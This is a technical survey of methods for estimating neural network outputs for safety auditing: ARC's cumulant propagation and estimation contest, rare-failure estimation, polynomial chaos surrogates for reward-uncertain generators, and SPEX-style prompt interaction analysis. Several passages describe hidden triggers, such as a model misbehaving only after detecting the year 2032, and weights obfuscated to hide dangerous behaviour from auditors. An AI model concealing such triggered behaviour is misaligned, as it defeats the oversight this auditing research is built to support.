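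To encourage others to improve on this, the Center launched a contest with the platform AIcrowd in May 2026, with $100,000 in prizes. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that the Center's methods "break down as the depth grows". Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and estimate the average output of each unit in the final layer within a limit on computation. According to AIcrowd, sampling is allowed, and entries score better for lower error and less computation.

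The first main phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey from August 2026, finds that sampling methods did best among the published entries. Adding third cumulants had reduced the error 46-fold at depth 4, but only 1.3-fold at depth 32. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, another contestant replaced a covariance-based estimator with a refined sampler, which scored 23 times better. However, the leading entries had errors far below those of any published entry, and their makers had not explained their methods, so the survey cannot show that sampling is best at this depth.

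The second phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units, and submissions closed on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. On these networks, cumulant propagation did much better than sampling. In September, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* described an entry, then ranked about tenth, that scored about 200 times better than plain sampling. Claude had written the entry's code under the contestant's direction.

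At this width, a full table of third cumulants has more than a billion entries, and even the paper's factored version would have needed 3.7 times the computing limit. 504aldo stored each layer's contribution to the third cumulants separately and compressed the older ones. The entry also approximated part of the fourth cumulants as a multiple of the covariances, with one factor per layer fitted on eight networks, which roughly halved the error. Its final mean squared error was about 185 times lower than that of the contest's example program, which tracks only means and covariances.

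The results fit the conjecture that the ratio of depth to width matters more than depth alone:

| Network | Layers ÷ width | Cumulant propagation compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 256 | 1/128 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 layers of 256 | 1/64 | 10 to 100 times better |
| 16 layers of 1,024 | 1/64 | About 200 times better |
| 8 layers of 256 | 1/32 | Worse when K reaches 4 |
| 32 layers of 256 | 1/8 | Worse among published entries |

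The comparison is rough, because the contest measured cost differently from the paper and 504aldo's entry included refinements of its own.

### Estimating rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center is mainly interested in averages because a failure probability is the average of a function that equals 1 when the network fails and 0 otherwise. Sampling is worst at estimating the small probabilities that matter most for safety. The Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and an auditor would need about 10¹⁸ random samples to see it. An auditor who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results.

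Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent. If all three always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. The auditor therefore needs a reason from the network or its inputs to treat them as independent.

A failure this rare can become common when the inputs change. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Some triggers would be impossible to test by sampling. The Center mentions a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of a large number that the testers cannot factorise.

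To test cumulant propagation on rare outputs, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in networks of width 256 with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They kept cumulants up to the third order, which took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities near two in a million, the relative error was under 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually return zero, and its typical relative error would be about 1,000%. Sampling would need more than 6 million samples to match the 30% error.

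The third cumulant matters much more for estimating small tail probabilities than for estimating the average output. If the input to the last step has a skewness (the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation) of 0.1, the probability that it lies more than four standard deviations above its mean is roughly double the Gaussian value of 3 in 100,000. Wu and colleagues compared their cumulant propagation method with two methods based on sampling. One estimates the mean and variance and assumes a Gaussian tail, and the other also estimates the third cumulant. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than both until the probability fell to around one in 50 million. Below that, no method did much better than always guessing zero.

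### Training on the estimate

The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so a developer can also use it in training. Ordinary training reduces the average loss on sampled inputs, which may never include a rare but disastrous one. Mechanistic training, as the Center calls it, would instead reduce an estimate of the loss calculated from the weights, which could account for such an input even if it was never sampled.

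Wu and colleagues tried this on a very small problem. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 8 units to imitate a random one with four hidden layers of 16 units. To calculate the loss, they treated the two networks as one larger network, gave both halves the same inputs, and used

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

where A and B are the two outputs. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with similar computation per step. One possible reason is that the estimate's errors are systematic, so they accumulate from step to step, while random sampling errors tend to cancel. Another is that training makes the weights less random.

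The same construction could in principle give Sobol indices. If two copies of a network receive the same value of input a and independent values of all other inputs, the covariance of their outputs equals the variance due to a alone. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

### The matching sampling principle

The Center believes that its results for random networks are one case of a general rule, the matching sampling principle. According to this conjecture, every type of network has an estimator that can match sampling when given an explanation of the particular network's structure. The explanation can be up to about as long as the list of weights, and people need not be able to understand it.

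To state this more precisely, the Center gives the network two inputs, c and x. The estimator G must estimate the average over x for a random choice of c, in about the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take, with an error of

E_c[(G(c) − E_x[f(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_c[Var_x f(c, x)].

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. The extra input c prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer, which it could do if there were only one average to estimate.

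The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the Center has not formally defined. It mainly means that the estimator must not assume that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. Suppose a network takes n on/off inputs, and the only available argument supports an average output of 0. If the output is 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator checks, a mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, while sampling would give 1. The mechanistic estimate is much worse if the network always returns 1, but the Center expects that there would then be a short explanation of that behaviour.

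The argument for the principle is that a large gap between a simple estimate and the truth must have a cause. Suppose a circuit returns 1 when "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true, and each input is independently true half the time. Treating the two conditions as independent gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the true average is 1/8 because both conditions depend on x₂. An explanation that includes this shared input corrects the estimate.

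Other gaps are due to chance. Suppose the output depends on 10 of 100 on/off inputs, and happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An estimator that identifies those 10 inputs can check every combination, while sampling takes about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%.

The Center also reports a solution to a problem closer to polynomial chaos, which is to estimate the probability that a random point satisfies a list of random linear conditions. This equals the probability that a one-layer ReLU network returns all zeros. The algorithm starts with the constant 1, multiplies it by a function that is 1 where the first condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and uses Hermite polynomials to replace the product with its best low-degree polynomial approximation. It repeats this for each remaining condition, and the mean of the last polynomial is the estimate. In effect, this builds a polynomial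 chaos expansion directly from the weights.

These successes support only part of the conjecture. The weights in both problems are random, so the estimator needs no explanation of their structure. Neither problem tests whether adequate explanations exist for trained networks, or whether anyone could find them.

### Why trained networks are harder

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants are the largest, but training can change this. For example, suppose ten independent variables are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and an eleventh equals their product. Any ten of the eleven are independent, so every joint cumulant of order ten or less is zero. A method that stopped at order ten would treat all eleven as independent, although any ten of them determine the last. The Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work even when a network has one very wide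 hidden layer and only its output weights are trained.

The Center's proposed remedy is to give the estimator "advice" about which high-order cumulants or other patterns to track. For the network with trained output weights, the advice would consist of coefficients of a high-degree Hermite expansion, and the Center reported partial progress on this problem in 2025. For deeper networks, one idea is to describe the weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so the estimator can treat whatever the structure doesn't explain as random.

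The advice would have to be built up during training, with an update after each step. The Center hopes that this would take no more computation than the training itself. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by one of its researchers, says that the Center does not fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

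Real inputs are another difficulty, since nobody has a formula for the prompts that people send to a language model. The post suggests using samples to learn the input distribution, and the weights to calculate what the network does with those inputs. It argues that sampling the inputs is safe because nothing has shaped them to deceive testers, as training may have done to the network. This argument is weaker when attackers write some of the prompts. Estimating catastrophic risk also requires a mathematical definition of a catastrophic output.

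Cryptography gives another reason for doubt. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than running it would. If a network's weights could hide a dangerous behaviour in this way, no practical analysis of the finished weights would find it. The Center's answer is to observe training and record each structure as it forms. An outside auditor would then need more than the weights: either access to the training process or a trustworthy record of it.

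## Sequence generators trained on uncertain rewards

An auditor who controls the training process can retrain the network under slightly different conditions and see how its behaviour changes. This is useful when developers are unsure about the reward, the score a model is trained to maximise. The reward often comes from another network fitted to limited data, and different data would have given a different reward.

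*Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates*, which Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru and colleagues first posted in October 2025, treats the reward as the random input to a polynomial chaos expansion. The surrogate predicts how a model would have behaved if it had been trained on a different reward, so its Sobol indices describe a population of possible models, not the one a developer deploys.

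A generative flow network builds an object through a sequence of choices, such as the ingredients of a chemical reaction. Training adjusts the probability of each choice so that the network produces finished objects in proportion to their reward.

### From rewards to action probabilities

The method has three steps:

1. Train an ensemble of networks, each on a different version of the reward, and set some aside for testing.
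2. Use principal component analysis to reduce each version of the reward to a few numbers, and treat these as independent Gaussian inputs.
3. Fit Hermite expansions that predict the networks' action probabilities from these numbers.

Each model run is now a complete training run, so an auditor who can only query or read the finished network cannot use the method.

In the third step, the expansions predict log-ratios of probabilities. If a network chooses among K options with probabilities p₁ to p_K, the outputs are

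yₖ = ln(pₖ/p_K), for k from 1 to K − 1.

Converting the predictions back with softmax always gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. Log-ratios can also depend on the reward in a simple way. Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, use a standard formula for training that maximises a reward r but penalises departures from a starting model π₀. With a penalty of strength β, the best model gives action a a probability proportional to π₀(a)·exp(r(a)/β), and therefore

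ln(π(a)/π(b)) = ln(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

For a single choice, the log-ratio is exactly linear in the rewards, so a degree-1 expansion would be enough. With a sequence of choices, the probability of an early choice depends on the total reward of everything that could follow it. The log-ratio then contains logarithms of sums, which need higher degrees and create interactions.

### Choosing a chemical reaction

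The main chemistry task used 4,599 measured Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, which join carbon to nitrogen. The flow network chose one of 4 catalysts, then one of 3 bases, one of 16 aryl halides and one of 24 additives. Its reward came from a small neural network that predicted the yield. To vary the reward, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues trained many such predictors, each on 30% of the reactions.

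They fitted the surrogate to 50 flow networks and tested it on another 100. Five principal components explained 30.1% of the variance in the reward, and capping the total degree at 3 gave 56 terms. The total variance was about 71 for the choice of catalyst and 179 for the choice of additive. They concluded that the choice of catalyst is robust to uncertainty in the reward and the choice of additive is fragile.

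These totals are hard to compare because the catalyst has 3 log-ratios and the additive has 23. If the totals are sums, the average variance per log-ratio is about 24 for the catalyst and 8 for the additive, which reverses the ranking. If they are averages, the choice of catalyst is not robust, because a change of one standard deviation multiplies the odds between two catalysts by about 4,600.

The order of the choices could also explain the difference. The catalyst comes first, and its probability depends on the summed rewards of the 1,152 recipes that contain it. The additive comes last, when each option completes one recipe, so errors in the predicted yields do not average out. Suppose all recipes are equally good and the errors in their log-rewards are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The log-ratio between two additives then has a variance of 0.5, while the log-ratio between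 two catalysts has a variance of about 0.0005. Real errors are correlated, which would narrow the gap between these variances. Retraining the networks to choose the additive first would show how much of the fragility comes from the order of the choices.

This task has only 4,608 possible recipes, and each can be built in only one way because the order is fixed. For any version of the reward, an auditor can therefore calculate the exact probability that a perfectly trained network would give a particular catalyst, by adding up the rewards of all recipes with that catalyst and dividing by the total reward of all recipes. Comparing this probability with the trained networks' results would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of imperfect training.

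### How well the surrogate fits

The surrogate's nominal 95% intervals had coverage of 1.00 for both the catalyst and the base, 0.97 for the aryl halide and 0.77 for the additive. The intervals were therefore too wide for the catalyst and base and much too narrow for the additive, the choice the study calls fragile.

One likely reason is that only 50 networks were used to fit 56 terms, which is too few to determine the coefficients. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues used ridge regression, so the Sobol indices depend partly on its penalty for large coefficients. The usual rule of two to three runs per term would require 112 to 168 networks.

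They reply that the shortfall is marginal and explains a "mild" underfit. But the expansion's mean absolute error was 0.153, compared with 0.041 for a small neural network and 0.027 for a Gaussian process. On a second task, reconstructing a protein signalling network, all three had errors of about 0.017. They favour the expansion because it gives Sobol indices directly and fits much faster than a Gaussian process. In the chemistry task, however, the Gaussian process took only two seconds to fit, which is negligible next to the half hour needed to train the networks.

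The early short version, *Quantifying policy uncertainty in generative flow networks with uncertain rewards*, tested the method on inferring which variables in a system influence each other. For that task, the first version of the study fitted 36 terms to 250 networks, about seven per term.

The five components also leave out 69.9% of the variance in the reward. This might not matter, since some differences between rewards don't affect the network's choices. But principal component analysis could also discard the differences that affect those choices most. An R² on the test networks could reveal this, but the Sobol indices would not.

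The researchers compared four ways to compress the reward, using 30 fitting networks. Coverage was between 0.98 and 1.00 for all four, although linear principal components captured only 45.0% of the variance and a nonlinear encoder captured 99.6%. They conclude that coverage is robust to the choice of compression. However, intervals that are too wide will contain the true values whichever method they use. The 99.6% figure also needs checking on new rewards, because a flexible encoder can memorise a small number of examples.

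Comparisons of whole distributions gave the worst results. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the shares of two samples that fall below the same value. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues used it to compare the surrogate's predictions with the test networks' outputs for each action at each step.

| Task | Fitting networks | Test networks | Terms | Distributions that passed |
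|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves on a discrete grid | 50 | 100 | 21 | 1 of 25 |
| Moves on a continuous plane | 50 | 100 | 21 | 3 of 20 |
| Building a formula to fit noisy data | 100 | 50 | 21 | 0 of 63 |
| Chemical reactions | 50 | 100 | 56 | 0 of 47 |

They reply that the test is highly sensitive to any departure from the Gaussian inputs that the expansion assumes, and they treat coverage as the main check. But with only 100 test networks and a correction for 47 comparisons, the test can reject a distribution only if the largest gap is nearly 20 percentage points. If the Gaussian assumption is wrong, the Sobol indices are affected too.

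### What the theorems prove

The study's main theorem gives the number of networks needed for accurate Sobol indices. With L fitting networks, every single-input index is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

L ≥ P + 4Pσ²·ln(Kd/δ)/(D·ε²),

where P is the number of terms, K the number of log-ratios, d the number of inputs and D the smallest variance of any log-ratio. The theorem assumes that the log-ratios depend smoothly on the inputs, that the inputs are independent and Gaussian, and that the networks are drawn independently. Anything the inputs do not explain must behave like Gaussian noise with variance σ². The proof leaves out the error from capping the degree.

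For the chemistry task, with ε and δ both 0.05, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues calculate a minimum of 57 networks, one more than the number of terms. This requires the noise variance to be less than about two millionths of D. If it were 1% of D, the minimum would rise to about 5,200 networks. The true figure may be above 1%, because the inputs leave out most of the variance in the reward and training is random. An auditor could measure the noise from training by training several networks on the same reward.

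The logarithm in the formula also does not follow from the printed proof. The proof uses Markov's inequality and adds up the failure probabilities over all log-ratios, inputs and steps. This gives a factor of KdT/δ, where T is the number of steps, instead of ln(Kd/δ). For the chemistry task the factor is 1,200 instead of 5.7, and with 1% noise the minimum becomes about 1.1 million networks. Far fewer may be enough, since this is only an upper bound on the number needed, but the theorem does not support an ensemble of 50.

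The researchers also state five shorter theorems and report that four have been checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. Two of these show that softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1. The other two prove much less than their names suggest. The "convergence rate" theorem proves that some number is no larger than C/pˢ, where p is the degree and s the smoothness, but does not connect this number to the error of an expansion. The "uncertainty propagation" theorem proves that there is a positive number no larger than the product of two given positive numbers, and the product itself is such a number.

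The fifth theorem bounds how much the probabilities can change when the log-ratios change. Lean has checked only the case of large changes, and the other cases rest on a written argument. The theorem on the number of networks is not among the five, so Lean has not verified that the expansions converge or that the Sobol indices are accurate.

### A small arithmetic generator

Another experiment is closer to language models. Developers sometimes train language models with a process reward model, a network that scores each step of the language model's reasoning. The reward model learns from a limited number of human judgements, so its scores are uncertain. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues imitated this setup with a small generator that writes arithmetic in five steps, choosing among 16 symbols at each step. They call it an "LLM GFlowNet", but it is a recurrent network with 64 hidden units.

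They fitted degree-5 expansions to 30 networks and tested them on another 50. Two principal components captured 24.4% of the variance in the reward. The nominal 95% intervals had only 68% coverage, so real networks differed from each other more than the surrogate predicted. The reward variance that the two components left out is a plausible cause.

The average total Sobol indices were 0.67 and 0.93. With two inputs, the total indices add up to 1 plus the interaction's share of the variance, so the interaction accounts for 60% of the surrogate's variance. This may not reflect anything about the generators, because 10 of the 20 nonconstant terms contain both inputs. If the regression had fitted pure noise and spread it evenly over the terms, the interaction would have accounted for 50%.

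A related experiment, in which the generator chose among ten reasoning strategies, has the same problem more severely. It used 15 networks to fit 21 terms, and the interaction's share was between 45% and 65% at every step.

For the arithmetic generator, fitting the surrogate took 0.005 seconds and drawing 10,000 samples of the action probabilities took 0.049 seconds, compared with about half an hour to train the ensemble. The study describes this as a speedup of about 33,000 times, but the surrogate cannot be fitted until the ensemble has been trained. Training 10,000 networks at the same rate would take about 62 hours, so the method is about 125 times faster overall.

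### Ensembles of large language models

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues did not test a full-sized language model because they lacked the computing power. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the training time required. A recurrent network with 64 units has around 25,000 parameters, and a language model with 7 billion has 280,000 times as many. If training time grew in proportion, the ensemble's half hour on one graphics processor would become 140,000 hours, or 1,750 hours per model. The estimate could be far too high, because tiny networks leave most of a processor idle, or far too low, because language models write thousands of tokens instead of five.

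The number of training runs is a safer guide. The arithmetic experiment used 80 networks in total, so a developer copying its design would have to repeat the relevant stage of training 80 times. With five components and a maximum degree of 3, the developer would need at least 112 models for fitting, plus more for testing. Repeating a short fine-tuning run that many times might be affordable for a small model, but repeating the main training of a leading model would not be.

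The developer would also need a distribution of plausible rewards. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes two ways to get one, from an ensemble of reward models or from a language model prompted to give a range of scores for each answer. The second method treats every score in the range as equally likely, which would suit Legendre polynomials. But it gives a separate uncertain input for every answer, so the developer would still have to compress these inputs.

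In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 235 billion parameters using a method based on flow networks. An earlier method was unstable, and in one run its gradients exploded in 55 of 421 training steps. Such instability would be a particular problem for an ensemble because it would add differences between models that are unrelated to the reward.

Sharing most of the parameters would greatly reduce the time and memory needed to train an ensemble. Menet and colleagues trained 16 versions of a language model that share everything except small additions to the final layer. This took 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than training a single model. If the extra time grew in proportion to the number of versions, training 80 would take about 40% more time than training one.

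However, all the versions help to train the shared parameters. If each version had a different reward, every reward would influence every version, and the networks would lose the independence that the theorem on Sobol indices requires. Freezing the shared parameters would solve this, but the surrogate would then describe only how the reward affects the final layer.

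## Which parts of a prompt interact in a language model

Few auditors can retrain a large language model, but many can send it altered versions of a prompt. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) builds a surrogate from such queries. It divides one prompt into parts, such as words, sentences or documents, and replaces some of them with a placeholder. Each part is represented by a variable that equals +1 if the part is kept and −1 if it is replaced. Computer scientists call the polynomial chaos expansion for such variables a Boolean Fourier expansion.

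The output has to be a single number. For a classifier, this is the logit of one class. For a model that generates text, Kang and colleagues measure how probable the model's original answer is given the masked prompt. The surrogate therefore describes what in the prompt supports that answer, but not what the model would generate instead.

### An interaction as a coefficient

Kang and colleagues give the example of a film review that contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose an auditor masks only "never", "fails" and "impress", and a sentiment classifier returns these invented scores, where positive numbers mean a favourable review:

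| "never" | "fails" | Score with "impress" kept | Score with "impress" masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 6 | 4 |
| Kept | Masked | −2 | −4 |
| Masked | Kept | −2 | −4 |
| Masked | Masked | 2 | 0 |

Call the three switches a, b and c. Multiplying each score by the value of ab and averaging, as in the earlier example with two switches, gives the pair a coefficient of 3. The whole expansion is

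f = a + b + c + 3ab.

The score's variance is 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12, and the interaction between "never" and "fails" accounts for 75% of it. A surrogate without interactions would have an R² of only 0.25. In that surrogate, "never" and "fails" would each make the review slightly more favourable, although masking either one alone lowers the actual score from 6 to −2.

SHAP, a widely used method for explaining predictions, has the same limitation. It gives each part its Shapley value, which is the average change in the output from adding that part to the prompt, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. In terms of the expansion, a part's Shapley value is twice the sum of c(S)/|S| over the odd-sized groups S that contain it. Pairs contribute nothing, so all three words in the example get a value of 2.

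### Finding the large coefficients by decoding

A prompt with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and more than 8 trillion groups of five. The sparse regression methods described earlier need a list of candidate terms, and this list would be far too long. SPEX finds the large coefficients without listing the candidates, by choosing the masks in a special way:

1. Create eight master switches, and connect each one to a random half of the parts. Flipping a master switch toggles all the parts connected to it. The 256 settings of the master switches give 256 masks.
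2. Run the model on these masks and compute the 256 coefficients of the output as a function of the master switches. Each one is the sum of many of the prompt's own coefficients, which have all fallen into the same "bin". If only a few of the prompt's coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them.
3. Toggle a fixed set of parts in all 256 masks and run the model again. A coefficient changes sign if the set contains an odd number of its members. Repeat this with other sets, and use the pattern of sign changes to work out which group of parts dominates each bin.
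4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from all the bins, and look for more.

In the example, toggling "never" turns a + b + c + 3ab into −a + b + c − 3ab. The coefficient 3 changes sign when the auditor toggles either "never" or "fails", but not "impress", so it must belong to the pair "never" and "fails".

Toggling one part at a time would require 1,000 repetitions for a prompt of 1,000 parts. Kang and colleagues reduce this to 55 by toggling larger, overlapping sets of parts, chosen with a BCH code, which was designed to correct errors in digital messages. The sign changes act as the check digits of a message that is almost entirely zeros, with a one for each part in the group. A standard decoder then recovers the message, which identifies the group. The result is certain to be correct if the number of parts in the group plus the number of misread signs is at most 5.

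SPEX repeats the procedure with three independent sets of master switches, because two large coefficients that share a bin in one set will probably be in separate bins in another. The total is 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model calls, where the 56 is one untoggled run plus 55 toggled ones. Fitting all single parts and pairs by least squares would take at least a million calls.

### How well SPEX fits

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small language model, classified 160 film reviews. In the other two, Llama 3.2 3B answered 100 questions from each of two datasets. HotpotQA asks about several Wikipedia articles, and DROP asks questions about a passage that require counting or arithmetic. They divided the HotpotQA examples into sentences and the DROP examples into words. For each prompt, they measured R², which they call faithfulness, on 10,000 new random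 masks. The table shows averages for some of the prompt lengths.

| Task | Parts | Model calls | Terms kept | R² of SPEX | R² without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 | 16,128–21,504 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Reviews | 128–255 | 31,488–35,328 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 16,128–21,504 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
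| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 27,648–31,488 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 21,504–27,648 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 39,168–43,008 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Interactions improve the fit in every row, but by only 0.07 to 0.12 for the longest prompts of each task. The perfect score for the shortest reviews is expected because a prompt of up to 14 words has fewer possible masks than the calls SPEX budgets for it. On long DROP passages, the surrogate leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained, so an interaction missing from its list could still be important. When a prompt was short enough to list every pair, a regression on single parts and pairs did about as well as SPEX. For HotpotQA prompts of 32 to 63 sentences, the regression had an R² of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for SPEX.

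HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. In one prompt of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. On prompts short enough for other interaction methods to run, SPEX found interactions that matched the labels better than those found by the other methods.

SPEX works with any model whose interface returns probabilities. Kang and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o mini and a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The model judged the statement "You should not pull the lever" to be false 92.1% of the time, although nobody is in danger. The surrogate contained a four-way interaction between the two mentions of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" that favoured the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model has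 overfitted to the original puzzle. An auditor could test this by describing the same situation without those words.

For Llama 3.2 3B, the surrogate indicated that many words in the prompt's last sentence, a remark about not having stretched, pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Removing the sentence to test this raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. This test is useful evidence because it compares the surrogate's prediction with the model's behaviour on a prompt that reads naturally.

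### Reading interactions from boosted trees

Tens of thousands of calls for one prompt are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a group of parts has a large coefficient, its smaller subgroups usually do too. To test this, they ran SPEX on film reviews and captioned images until R² exceeded 0.9. They then took each group with one of the largest coefficients, removed one member at a time, and checked whether the remaining group also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, it did more than 80% of the time.

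ProxySPEX then works as follows:

1. Run the model on random masks.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Each tree is a short series of questions about which parts are present, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Convert the trees into an exact Fourier expansion and keep the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in two of the tasks.
4. Refit these coefficients to the original outputs if cross-validation shows an improvement.

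The conversion in step 3 uses a simple rule. Suppose a tree first asks whether a part x is present, and the expansions of the two branches are K if it is and M if it is not. The whole tree is then

(K + M)/2 + x(K − M)/2.

For the review, averaging over "impress" gives a tree that splits first on "never" and then on "fails". The branch is 1 + 4b if "never" is present and −1 − 2b if it is masked. The rule gives b + a(1 + 3b) = a + b + 3ab, which recovers the interaction.

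The tests used the same three tasks and a fourth with images and captions, on prompts with 60 to 512 parts. The paper's main text and appendix list different Llama models for the two question-answering tasks, so it is unclear whether the larger model had 3 or 8 billion parameters. For a prompt with n parts, Butler and colleagues used between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n calls, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 parts. Their surrogate fit about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear one. ProxySPEX matched SPEX's fit with about a tenth as many calls, but it was only three to five times faster overall because fitting the trees also takes time.

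Like some of the adaptive expansions described earlier, boosted trees can miss an interaction whose members have no effect of their own, because splitting on any one member first doesn't improve the fit. Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees fitted artificial functions poorly when the functions were made of ten random five-way interactions with no smaller ones. An auditor should therefore not rely on ProxySPEX alone. A rare trigger, such as the ten-condition example earlier, would be hard to find with random masks of any kind.

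### Masked prompts are unlike real ones

In SPEX and ProxySPEX, the switches are independent because the auditor chooses the masks, but the resulting prompts are very different from anything a user would write. If each of 1,000 words has an even chance of being masked, about 99.8% of the masks keep between 450 and 550 words. The test masks come from the same distribution, so a high R² is weak evidence that the surrogate is accurate for the complete prompt or for one with a few words missing. The placeholders themselves may also affect the model's output.

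The masking rate can change which parts look important, as it did in Fel and colleagues' tests on film reviews. In the review example, the pair "never" and "fails" accounts for 75% of the variance when the auditor keeps each word half the time. If the auditor keeps each word 90% of the time, the pair's share falls to 12%, while the individual shares of "never" and "fails" rise from 8% to 42% each. When nearly all words are present, masking "never" almost always damages the phrase, so most of its effect no longer depends on whether "fails" is there.

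Masking whole sentences or documents produces more natural prompts than masking individual words. An auditor can also write the optional sentences so that the prompt reads well with any combination of them.

### Inputs that depend on each other

An auditor could study how the output varies over natural prompts, in which some parts tend to occur together, instead of making the parts independent. The ordinary expansion is then no longer orthonormal. Suppose two switches a and b are each equally likely to be +1 or −1 but agree in 90% of prompts. The output a + b has a variance of 3.6, while the squared coefficients add up to only 2. The other 1.6 comes from the correlation between the switches and cannot be attributed to either one alone.

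Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, adapt the expansion to dependent switches. For each group S, they divide the usual product of switches by the probability of the observed combination:

ψ_S(x) = (product of the switches in S) ÷ (2^|S| · p_S(x)),

where p_S(x) is the probability that the switches in S have the values they have in x. To average ψ_S times some other function, one multiplies by the same probability, which cancels the denominator. The average of ψ_S times any function of a smaller subgroup is therefore zero, just as it is for independent switches. Each term then contains only what its subgroups cannot explain. Terms for groups that are not nested can still be correlated, however, so the squared coefficients do not give Sobol indices that add up to 1.

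The formula fails if any combination has zero probability. Many different expansions then fit equally well, and Ferrere and colleagues choose one by penalising large coefficients, though they acknowledge that no principle determines the best choice. This is a serious problem for text, since most combinations of words never occur in natural prompts. They tested the method on data about proteins, mushrooms, chess positions and computing times rather than on text, with 13 to 233 switches. For neural networks trained on four of these datasets, expansions with no interactions beyond pairs had an R² between 0.66 and 0.93.

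In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) do the same for continuous inputs. They multiply Legendre polynomials, as in ordinary polynomial chaos, and divide each product by the joint probability density of its inputs. They prove that every function with finite variance has a unique and stable expansion of this kind, provided the density is bounded and stays above some positive minimum throughout a box. When the inputs are independent and uniform, the terms are the usual Legendre products, apart from scaling.

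In practice, the analyst has to estimate the density from data. On six tabular datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, expansions whose terms involve at most two inputs reached an R² between 0.88 and 0.99 for ordinary neural networks. Ferrere and colleagues leave the statistical error of their estimates to later research. The method seems better suited to the factory classifiers than to prompts, because brightness and camera angle are continuous and may well be correlated on a production line. But the density condition would fail in a factory where some combinations of brightness and angle never occur.

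### The same question in another wording

Each surrogate in SPEX and ProxySPEX describes one prompt. Another prompt has different parts, so its coefficients don't correspond to those of the first. Each prompt therefore needs its own surrogate, and an audit of 100 long prompts with SPEX would take about four million calls. Even a trivial change to the same prompt may change the interactions.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured which parts of a prompt interact in 50 open models. They took multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, ARC and MMLU, and put each question into five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. They masked words in the question and the options but never in the template. One question has 13 words that can be masked, so testing every combination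 of masked words in all five templates takes 5 × 2¹³ = 40,960 calls.

Their interactions differ from Fourier coefficients. The effect of a group counts only when all its words are present, and they calculate it by starting from a fully masked question and adding words. For the pair "never" and "fails" with "impress" masked, it is

4 − (−4) − (−4) + 0 = 12.

They also use a second kind of interaction, which takes effect when at least one word in the group is present. To compare two templates, they divide the change in each important interaction by its average size across the two. The result is 0 if the interaction stays the same and 2 if it changes sign or disappears.

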